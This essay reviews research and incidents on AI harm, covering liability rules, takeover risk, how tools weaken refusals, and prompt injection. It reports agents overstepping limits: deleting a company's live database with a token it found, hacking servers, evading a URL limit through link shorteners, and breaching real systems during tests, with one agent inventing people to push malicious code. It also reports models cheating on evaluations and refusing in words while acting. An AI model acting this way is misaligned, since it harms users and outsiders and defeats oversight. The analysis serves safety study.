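Their main example is Molly Russell, a British girl who died by suicide in 2017 after social media recommenders showed her material that romanticised self-harm. They count her decision to end her life as one reaction, but exclude her distress because she didn't choose it. A chemical attack with a weapon designed by an AI system would take two reactions, making the weapon and releasing it.

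Summers and Coronado leave the exact thresholds to a panel of developers, academics and legislators. To see how the rule might work, suppose the threshold equals the number of the severity category:

| Case | Human steps | Threshold | Directly responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user dies by suicide after a harmful conversation | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| A patient stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice and dies | 1 | 3 | Yes |
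| An attacker makes and releases a biological weapon, killing many | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| A swindler sends an email that a chatbot wrote, and one victim pays | 2 | 1 | No |
| An operator publishes a forged document, a newspaper repeats it, and many readers act on it | 3 | 2 | No |

It makes sense that the rule is strictest about mass death, where waiting for proof would be worst, and that a developer can't escape responsibility under it just because a person acted last. OpenAI's argument in the Raine case would therefore fail if it rested only on the user's own choices.

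But the number of steps doesn't measure how much the text contributed. If a chatbot urged someone to call a crisis line and they died anyway, there would still be one step between the conversation and the death. In the biological case, the rule gives the same result whether the model supplied a crucial idea or repeated a textbook. Summers and Coronado do say that the system must be a significant cause, so a court could first ask whether it was. The court would then need evidence like that from the biology trials, and the number of steps would matter less.

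The count also depends on how someone describes the events. Summers and Coronado treat making a weapon as one reaction because the tasks involved can happen in any order. But an attacker has to buy the materials before using them, so a strict reader could count another reaction, and a lawyer for the developer would have an incentive to count more.

A better test might start with what the text added to what the person could already do, whether the developer could have foreseen the use, and how many people had a real chance to stop it. The Mercatus proposal counts a frightened teenager, a doctor and a newspaper editor as one step each, but they aren't equally likely to catch a dangerous mistake.

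### Could a language model take over?

The deaths in these lawsuits are far from the most extreme harm that people fear, which is an AI system taking control of the world. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, compared the models of the time with seven characteristics that earlier writers had linked to takeover. Six are abilities: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. The seventh is having dangerous goals. In simplified form, Baum wrote the risk as

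R = P(able to take over) × P(catastrophe, given that ability).

The first probability depends on the six abilities and the second on the system's goals. Baum judged the first to be low, perhaps very low. He considered strategizing arguably the most important ability, and GPT-4 had trouble with the simple planning needed to write a sentence that still made sense with its words reversed. He thought models were most promising at manipulation and economic work. He recommended watching all seven characteristics for warning signs, and didn't think extreme measures were justified unless such signs appeared.

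Several of the developments Baum discussed have since appeared. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that models can out-persuade experts, at least for a while. Baum also wrote that models would need further abilities to carry out cyberattacks by themselves. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test in July 2026 found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Baum had said that models doing most of the leading research on new models would be a much bigger concern than the limited self-improvement he saw in 2024. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for the ability to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

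His conclusion about the abilities of current models is therefore out of date. The evidence about their goals is less clear. Investigators thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, which doesn't justify the attack but is a much narrower goal than ruling the world.

The agents also had tools. Baum had expected that language models might add to the risk mainly as parts of larger systems, and this is closer to what happened than a chatbot gaining power through conversation alone. Manipulation is the only one of his six abilities that a text-only model can use directly on the world. It would need people to run its code, build its inventions and spend its money. A few well-placed people might be enough, but the persuasion experiments measure how strangers' opinions change after a short chat, not whether a model could get an engineer to break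 the rules for it month after month.

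## Controlled comparisons of the same language model with and without tools

A language model's mistakes have greater effects when it has tools, because software can act on them directly. Tools might also make the model behave worse. Researchers have tested this by giving the same model the same requests with and without tools.

The two possibilities affect different parts of a simple formula:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

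Suppose a model without tools attempts something harmful in 10% of risky conversations, and half of its attempts succeed, so harm occurs in 5% of those conversations. If tools make every attempt succeed but don't change how often the model attempts harm, harm occurs in 10%. If tools also lead the model to attempt harm in 40% of conversations, harm occurs in 40%.

### How a tool call works

Before a conversation starts, software adds a description of each tool to the model's input. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool. Its description is a structured block of text that contains the tool's name, "get_weather", a sentence about what it does, and the inputs it takes (a city and a temperature unit).

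If a user asks whether to take an umbrella in Oslo, the model writes a call in a fixed format, with the tool's name and the word "Oslo". Ordinary software recognises the format, looks up the weather and adds the result to the model's input. The model then runs again on the longer text and either makes another call or answers the user. The call has no effect outside the model until the software runs it, so the software can check the call first and block it.

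*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides a fuller version of this loop into eight stages, including planning, choosing an action, observing its result and reflecting on it. Simple agents skip some stages, while others repeat several stages many times. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers and concluded that a model's safety training does not fully carry over when the model becomes an agent.

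### A bank with a $1,000 limit

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank whose rules banned any single transfer above $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. They tested two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in three conditions. In the first, the model could only chat. In the other two, it had a transfer tool, and the bank let forbidden transfers through in one and blocked them in the other. Each model received 50 prompts of each of five kinds in every condition, for a total of 1,500 runs.

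None of the prompts was an attack. Some were plain requests, while others called the payment an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency. The table gives the share of text-only replies that advised breaking the rules, and the share of runs with tools in which the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer:

| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
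|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (baseline) | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, the user asked for a transfer of $2,000 and described it as an internal matter. Without tools, the model said it couldn't make the transfer because of the limit. With tools and the permissive bank, it announced two transactions and sent $1,000 twice. Each payment was within the limit, so a safeguard that checked only the size of each transfer would have allowed both. With the stricter bank, the model tried to send the full $2,000 and the bank blocked it.

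The last two results are puzzling because the model's first call should have been the same in both banks. Yu and colleagues report that the model received the same information in both, and they set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the highest-scoring token. They don't explain why the first call differed.

A bigger weakness is that the text-only model had no transfer tool, so it could not break the rule by acting and could easily write "I cannot transfer $2,000." A closer comparison would ask the text-only model to write the exact payment order for a clerk to enter, then count how many orders broke the rules. A text-only model may also decline a harmful request only because it lacks the tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by counting a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly objects to the harm.

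Yu and colleagues also claim "perfect compliance" without tools in their abstract, but their own results show Mistral breaking the rules in 2% to 18% of its replies to three kinds of request. In emergencies, it broke them 18% of the time with or without tools. Both models are also old (Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024). Still, Llama's change on plain requests, from none of 50 runs to 63%, is far too large to be due to chance.

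### Attempted and completed violations

A model attempts a violation when it makes a forbidden call, and completes one when the software carries out the call. Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs with arithmetic prompts but completed them in 41%. This gap probably reflects only how the researchers divided the runs, since the bank blocked forbidden transfers in half of the runs with tools, and 41 is exactly half of 82. If so, the gap isn't evidence of how well real safeguards work, although Yu and colleagues interpret it as unsafe behaviour that the bank stopped.

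Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) provide better evidence in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools containing private data in fields such as finance, law and education. Every model revealed private data less often when software blocked forbidden calls. Under neutral instructions, the drop ranged from 6 to 31 percentage points. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without blocking, though the study could have missed a change of less than about 10 points.

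In terms of the formula, blocking reduced the chance of success but left the chance of an attempt roughly unchanged. An evaluator would need to count both attempts and completed violations to measure the block's protection without underestimating what could happen if it failed.

### Tools that only examine pictures

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, avoid the main weakness of the bank experiment because their models produced a written answer both with and without tools. They tested 11 models that can read images on three collections of harmful requests, with a picture accompanying each request. The tools could label the picture, enlarge part of it, read any text in it or run code on it. None could affect anything else, so a rise in harmful answers would be a change in the model's behaviour and not just in what it could affect.

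All 11 models refused less often with tools. The rate of failure to refuse rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo, which had the largest increase. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points. This is much smaller than the increase in the bank experiment, but it comes from newer models and a fairer comparison.

Takehi and colleagues also tested other explanations. The wording of the instructions made little difference, since tools raised failures by 3.8 points with short instructions and 4.2 points with longer ones. The information from the tools didn't seem to matter much either. When the only tool was a zoom function, models failed to refuse about 34% of the time whether it worked or just returned the original picture.

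One proposed explanation is that the harmful request gets buried as tool results accumulate. Takehi and colleagues looked at requests that a model had refused without tools and found that it refused fewer of them in runs with more tool calls. But a model that has decided to refuse has little reason to keep examining the picture, so the extra calls could result from its decision to help. More convincingly, repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer reduced the rate of failed refusals by 7.6% on average.

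### The format of tool descriptions

Pan and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write a harmless version of each of 400 harmful requests, keeping the situation and the available tools as similar as possible. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in an ordinary chat but only 3% in an agent format, which adds a description of the agent's role, instructions for calling tools, and descriptions of the tools.

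To find out which addition mattered, the researchers examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gave a "refusal direction", r. For a new request with activations h, the refusal score is

s = (h · r) / ‖r‖.

A high score means the model internally treats the request more like a harmful one. Pan and colleagues then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means every harmful request scored higher than every harmless one.

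| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for calling tools also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Structured tool descriptions also added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same, but with plain-text tool descriptions | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| The same, but with nonsense words in the structured descriptions | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
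| Ordinary chat, lengthened to match the agent's input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The structured tool descriptions caused the largest drop in separation in all three models, and comparison with the longer chat shows that length alone doesn't explain it. Plain-text versions that kept each tool's name, purpose and inputs but removed the nested structure and technical labels restored between half and four-fifths of the lost separation. Replacing the meaningful words with nonsense while keeping the structure made little difference.

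The format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that training repeatedly pairs structured descriptions with action, so the format becomes a cue to act.

They tested this further by changing Llama's activations directly while keeping its input the same. Subtracting the average change that the structured format produced raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. This is good evidence that the format contributes to the problem, though the subtraction isn't a practical remedy. Doubling its strength made 77.5% of the outputs unusable.

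SafeKeep, a practical remedy, has the model judge each request using plain-text descriptions before it receives the structured ones. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. The same check with structured descriptions raised it to only 45.0%, so about half of the gain came from adding the check and half from changing the format.

Individual models varied widely around that average. Changing the format of the check raised refusals by 66 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 36 points for Qwen3 8B, and only 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash. It lowered them by 9 points for GPT-5.4-mini. The effect may therefore be much weaker, or even reversed, in some commercial models.

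### A chatbot that becomes a web agent

Turning a chatbot into an agent changes more than the tool descriptions. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ten harmful requests, three times each. It refused every time as a chatbot, but as an agent browsing imitation websites, it complied in 14 of 30 runs (46.7%) and completed the harmful task in 10 (33.3%).

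The researchers also added the parts of the agent one at a time. Refusals fell by 20 percentage points when the model had to choose its actions step by step, and by another 20 when it could see web pages and a record of its earlier actions. Each drop represents only six of 30 runs, and repeated tries of the same request are not independent. The difference between the chatbot and the full agent is convincing, but how much each part contributed is much less certain.

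On real websites, the agent refused outright in 3 of 30 runs, compared with 16 on the imitation sites. Yet it completed only one harmful task on the real websites, because it struggled with the more complicated pages. Counting completed tasks would therefore make the real websites look safer, even though the agent was more willing to try there. The agent's lack of skill limited the harm, and this protection should shrink as agents get better at using websites.

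### Refusing in words but not in actions

A model can refuse a request in writing and carry it out in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira found that, under instructions that encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Some of these cases may be less alarming than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira judged the model's text after it had finished using tools, and in most fields they counted any call to a data tool as forbidden. A model that opened a file, saw that it was private and declined to share it would count as refusing in words while breaking the rule. Opening the file may still be wrong, but it is much less serious than sending the contents to someone.

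Claude's better record also came largely from using tools less. Under neutral instructions, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. When they used tools, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of runs.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares chat and tool use on matched requests for five models. With tools, each model made unsafe calls on between 11% and 54% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat. Some of this could be chance. If a model refused each request at random 70% of the time, with or without tools, it would fail to refuse 30% of the requests it had refused in chat, even though tools had no effect. To rule this out, researchers also need to count the requests a model refuses only when it has tools, or compare overall rates as Takehi and colleagues did.

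Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied seven small open models with a tool that fetches a web page. About a third of the models' harmful calls (33.6%) came with a written refusal. But a model can also leave the tool alone and give a harmful answer from memory, so Nawal and colleagues calculated the total as

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm, given a call) + P(no call) × P(harm, given no call).

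Mistral 7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, and all of those answers were harmful. It also gave harmful answers to 64.5% of the requests for which it made no call, so it answered about 67% of all harmful requests harmfully (0.078 × 1 + 0.922 × 0.645). Taking the tool away from this model would have prevented little harm. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, gave harmful answers after 60% of its calls and none when it didn't call the tool.

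### Training and safety checks

Training a model to refuse in text can also reduce its harmful tool calls, which suggests that refusals in text and in tool calls are not completely separate. Nawal and colleagues trained each of their models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the training data. In three of the seven models, harmful calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, while the models still made at least 95% of the harmless calls. The other four also lost some or all of their ability to use the tool normally, so their results are hard to interpret. The researchers ran the training only once per model.

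The software around a model can also greatly affect how often it refuses harmful requests. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful requests in a basic set-up. They refused more than 90% once the software added a separate step for thinking about safety and made refusal one of the available actions. The agents still completed 93% and 99% of harmless tasks. At least in these tests, developers could restore most of the refusals without removing the tools.

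### Cheating by current models

Most of the models in these comparisons are now at least several months old. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers newer ones. One of its 17 tests measures how often agents cheat by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The UK AI Security Institute has also found cheating in all of its capability tests, as it reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

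Gray Swan says that models often learn to cheat in training, when developers reward them for passing a check that they can pass without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan wants cheating rates very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. If an agent had 100 independent chances a day and a 0.8% probability of cheating on each, it would cheat at least once on 55% of days.

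A model that rarely cheats may still be unsafe in other ways. The tracker also measures prompt injection, where Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result: attackers compromised it within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for an open Nvidia model, and notes that a model's performance can vary greatly with the type of test.

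The cheating test has no text-only control, so it can't show whether tools made any of these models cheat more. A text-only model can also cheat, for example by inventing a calculation that leads to the expected answer. To measure the effect of tools, Gray Swan could repeat the same scenarios and ask each model to write out the commands it would use, without running them.

In the tracker, the highest cheating rate among models with tools is almost 80 times the lowest. Access to tools alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large if the models faced the same scenarios. Differences in training are a more likely cause. This supports the view that a model's goals and habits strongly affect how often it attempts something it shouldn't, while its tools still limit how much damage an attempt can do.

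## What agents with tools have done in use

In experiments, models often refuse fewer harmful requests when they have tools. How much this matters in ordinary use depends on which tools people give their agents. The broadest evidence comes from Stein's March 2026 study of tools that developers publish through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. Stein found 177,436 tools in 19,388 MCP servers, the small programs in which developers package these tools.

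### Which tools people give agents

A language model sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action tools. People who checked samples agreed with the model 81% of the time. About half of the published tools only read data and 36% are action tools, but people download the action tools much more. Among tools from registered companies, action tools rose from 21% to 71% of downloads in 16 months, an even larger increase than among all tools.

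Stein also separates narrow tools from general-purpose ones. A narrow tool works in one controlled setting, such as Coinbase's tool for sending cryptocurrency. A general-purpose tool, such as one that controls a web browser or a mouse, can reach almost anything a person at a computer can. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of tools that can act. By contrast, 95% of downloaded perception tools were narrow.

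The risks of a browser tool are harder to predict than those of a tool that transfers cryptocurrency. The transfer tool can lose money in fairly obvious ways, while the browser tool can download either a file the user needs or malware.

Stein lists five attributes of tools that widen an agent's action space:

| Attribute | Smaller action space | Larger action space | What Stein found |
|---|---|---|---|
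| Direct impact | Reading data | Changing something | Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads |
| Generality | One service or database | Any website or program | General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads |
| Stakes | Submitting feedback | Trading cryptocurrency | Servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in 13 months |
| Spread | One field of work or country | Many fields and countries | 67% of tools are for software and IT work, and the US accounts for about half of downloads |
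| Authorship | People write the tools | AI agents help to write them | Servers built with AI help rose from 6% to 62% of new ones in 13 months |

Authorship works differently from the other four attributes. A payment tool can send the same amount of money whoever wrote it, but agents that write tools can give other agents new abilities without waiting for a human developer.

Stein measures stakes crudely, by giving each tool the stakes of the occupation it supports. The occupation's stakes come from an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. By this measure, most action tools are medium-stakes because they support jobs such as computer systems administration, even though an administrator's tools can delete the only current copy of a company's records.

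### What download counts can show

A download shows that someone installed a server, but not what an agent did with it. If a company starts 1,000 virtual machines and each one installs the same email tool, that adds 1,000 downloads even if no agent sends an email. An agent could also send 1,000 emails through a single installed copy, which would count as one download.

Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. A server with nine tools for reading files and one for deleting them would therefore count as 90% perception, even if agents used it mainly to delete files. On npm, one of the two registries Stein used, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying one popular server could noticeably change the results.

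The counts also leave out private tools and most remotely hosted ones. Stein warns that they may mainly reflect what developers are trying out. The counts are still good evidence that developers have become more interested in agents that act, because the change is large and also appears among tools from established companies. They can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many actions the agents took.

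### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

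The agent was doing a routine job in "staging", a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed a token, a long password that lets software use an account, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that the token also allowed every other operation, including deletion.

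The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, which held live data. Railway's software interface (API) didn't require confirmation or check for live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased PocketOS's backups, which were on the same volume.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had a record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails.

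The agent's instructions told it never to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which Cursor's agent acknowledged a user's message, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands. Written instructions make an action less likely, but a token without permission to delete would have made the first agent's deletion impossible.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation even if it doesn't match how the model chose the command. If the explanation is right, the agent caused a serious loss without a harmful goal, through an ordinary mistake that a hurried employee might make.

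### Did PocketOS get its data back?

Reports conflict partly because they date from different days. Crane published his account a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. According to Tom's Hardware, he posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. PocketOS therefore lost access to its recent records for about three days but didn't lose them permanently.

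The accounts of the backups are also consistent. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate offsite "disaster backups" for every customer. The command made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable, and PocketOS couldn't reach the offsite copies without Railway's help.

Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but conceded that Railway's set-up process didn't make this choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes only restrict where a customer's software can act, not which operations it can perform, so Crane's request for a token that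 can only manage domains seems reasonable.

### How a 48-hour delay changed the severity

Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. After the incident, Railway (2026) added the same delay to the API. An agent with the same model, token and mistaken plan could still send the same command, but the owner would now have 48 hours to reverse it.

Suppose agents wrongly delete 100 live databases a year, and in 95 cases someone notices within 48 hours. Delaying permanent deletion by 48 hours would cut permanent losses from 100 to 5, even though the agents make just as many mistakes. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, so two days would have been more than enough in his case.

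An earlier incident suggests that the interface mattered at least as much as the AI. On 13 April, the user antjanlaban reported in *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same command while trying to fix a different fault. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. A person or a program using the API could therefore make the same mistake with the same result.

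Agents may still make such mistakes more often than people do. Abdelwahab argues, without giving figures, that agents take more steps, understand less about what depends on each system, and tend to carry on after an error when a person would stop and ask for help.

A delay works only for actions that someone can reverse. It would be useless if an agent had copied PocketOS's customer records to a public website, because nobody could undo the disclosure. It also gives little protection to data that nobody looks at for a week.

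Railway has another command, for deleting individual files, that does not run if an AI agent tries to use it, but this blocks only one way of deleting data. The agent in April did not use the website where Railway had put most of its safeguards.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which the company's models did things on real websites that they shouldn't have. It groups the cases into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit on one of the models' tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects.

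Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. One model got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to finish its calculations. Another took access tokens from the settings of a local government's online map, queried the map's server directly and got data that the public normally pays for. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", because the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The PocketOS agent similarly went looking for a token.

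Some cases look more like misunderstandings. Evaluators asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. It submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. People make this mistake too, but after doing it once they usually check the next form more carefully.

In the best-known case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It then submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't cover submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and wasn't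 trying to deceive anyone.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to officers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic didn't discover the submission until 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police the following week. The department called the delay unacceptable. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted time or directed suspicion at an innocent person, and nobody would have known to correct it for more than two months.

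Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes models that got into the systems of real companies and organisations without permission while taking security tests. The test instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the models could reach the real internet. The models' task was to attack a simulated computer, so the same behaviour would have been harmless if the set-up had matched its description. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than four others it described earlier.

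To look for similar cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. The search found no others as severe. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and the model could have done little harm in them, so the results don't give a rate of four in 481 million. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

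### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious incident in one of its own tests. It had given agents a difficult security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' safeguards against misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

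The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped the tests within an hour of noticing unusual network traffic, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

Although the models had similar access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. This suggests that the model affects how often an agent attempts something harmful. However, there is less independent evidence than these counts imply, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused.

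The set-up also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI hadn't thought that models with safety training would need this instruction. But some agents also went outside the exercise's limits when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents recognised that they were targeting real people.

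### Prompt injection

In these incidents, the agent was trying to finish a task from the people who ran it, but an attacker can also give an agent a task, through prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains invisible text telling AI assistants to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. The software adds the page to the model's input, which also contains the user's request. The model receives both as text and may follow the attacker's instruction.

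Because the agent has to read the instructions and also have a tool to carry them out, the expected number of successful attacks is roughly

pages read × share with hidden instructions × share the agent follows × share it has the tools to carry out.

If an agent reads 10,000 pages and 1 in 1,000 contains hidden instructions, it encounters 10 attacks. If it follows 5% of them and can carry out half of those it follows, the attacker can expect 0.25 successes. An agent that reads only its owner's files encounters almost no hidden instructions. An agent that can't send, buy or change anything can't carry out instructions to do those things, although a hidden instruction could still make it give the user a misleading answer. A text-only chatbot can be misled in the same way if the user pastes in a web page.

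General-purpose tools make it hard to separate reading from acting, since a browser that shows a page can also fill in a form on it. Even a tool that only fetches pages can send information out, because a web address can contain data. If an attacker gets an agent to request an address that ends with the user's password, whoever runs the website receives the password.

This probably explains why Anthropic limits the length of the URLs that some of its tools can fetch. Search Engine Journal reports that the limit is meant to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. Several Claude models evaded this limit with link-shortening services. They seem to have done this to finish ordinary tasks, but it weakened a protection against attackers.

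According to Stein, criminals have tricked agents into revealing private information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. These attackers don't need the victim's password, because the victim has already given the agent access.

### Cyberattacks with agents

Attackers also run their own agents. Stein notes that general-purpose tools for running code were used in cyber espionage in 2025, and adds that narrow tools, such as those that try many passwords, could make crime easier if they become popular. A jump in downloads of these narrow tools would therefore be an early sign that criminals can do more.

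Agents may make familiar attacks more frequent more than they widen the range of harm, because they can easily repeat a known method many times. The added frequency could still matter a great deal. If one attempted break-in out of 1,000 succeeds, a person who makes 50 attempts a week will succeed about once every 20 weeks. An agent that makes 5,000 attempts a week will succeed about five times a week, without being any more skilful. A company that fixes the weakness behind most of those successes also prevents many more break-ins than it used to, which fits AISI's advice that ordinary good security is still the most effective response and matters more as AI advances.

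### Harms that text alone could not have caused

A text-only model could have written the words or code in all of these cases, but someone else would have had to use them:

| Event | What a text-only model could have done | Who would have had to do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Suggest the wrong command | A developer with a suitable token |
| False police tip | Write the tip | Someone willing to submit it |
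| UK test incident | Write the code and messages | Someone willing to create the false identities and send them |
| Theft by prompt injection | Tell the user to send money | The user |
| Cyberattacks with agents | Explain methods and write code | An attacker carrying out each step |

In a deliberate cyberattack, the attacker is willing to carry out the steps, so they could do the same kind of harm with a chatbot that only produces text, though more slowly. It is less clear whether the PocketOS deletion would have happened with such a chatbot. A tired developer might have run a bad command it suggested, and antjanlaban made the same mistake, apparently without using a chatbot. But a developer would first have had to pick out a token and the volume to delete, and might have noticed which database it was.

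The police tip and the UK incident are the clearest examples of harm that needed tools. Anthropic's staff had no reason to send the police a made-up sighting, and AISI's staff would not have deceived a stranger to solve an exercise. If the models had only been able to produce text, that text would have stayed in a transcript. Thefts by prompt injection also need tools when the victim never sees a request for money.

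The most direct effect of tools in these cases is therefore that harm can happen without anyone choosing or foreseeing it. The evidence that tools make the worst harm more severe is weaker so far. PocketOS recovered its data, the police never read the tip, and the maintainer rejected the code, while families have blamed several deaths on chatbots that only wrote text.

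## Can limits on outputs and tools be kept?

Limits on what an agent can do protect people only while they stay in place. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, would stop protecting people if the company dropped it for customers who wanted faster deletions. Gwern predicted in 2016 that competition would gradually weaken such limits.

### Gwern's prediction ten years later

Gwern expected agents to replace tools because customers would prefer systems that finish the job and because taking actions would make systems more intelligent. The first reason has held up better.

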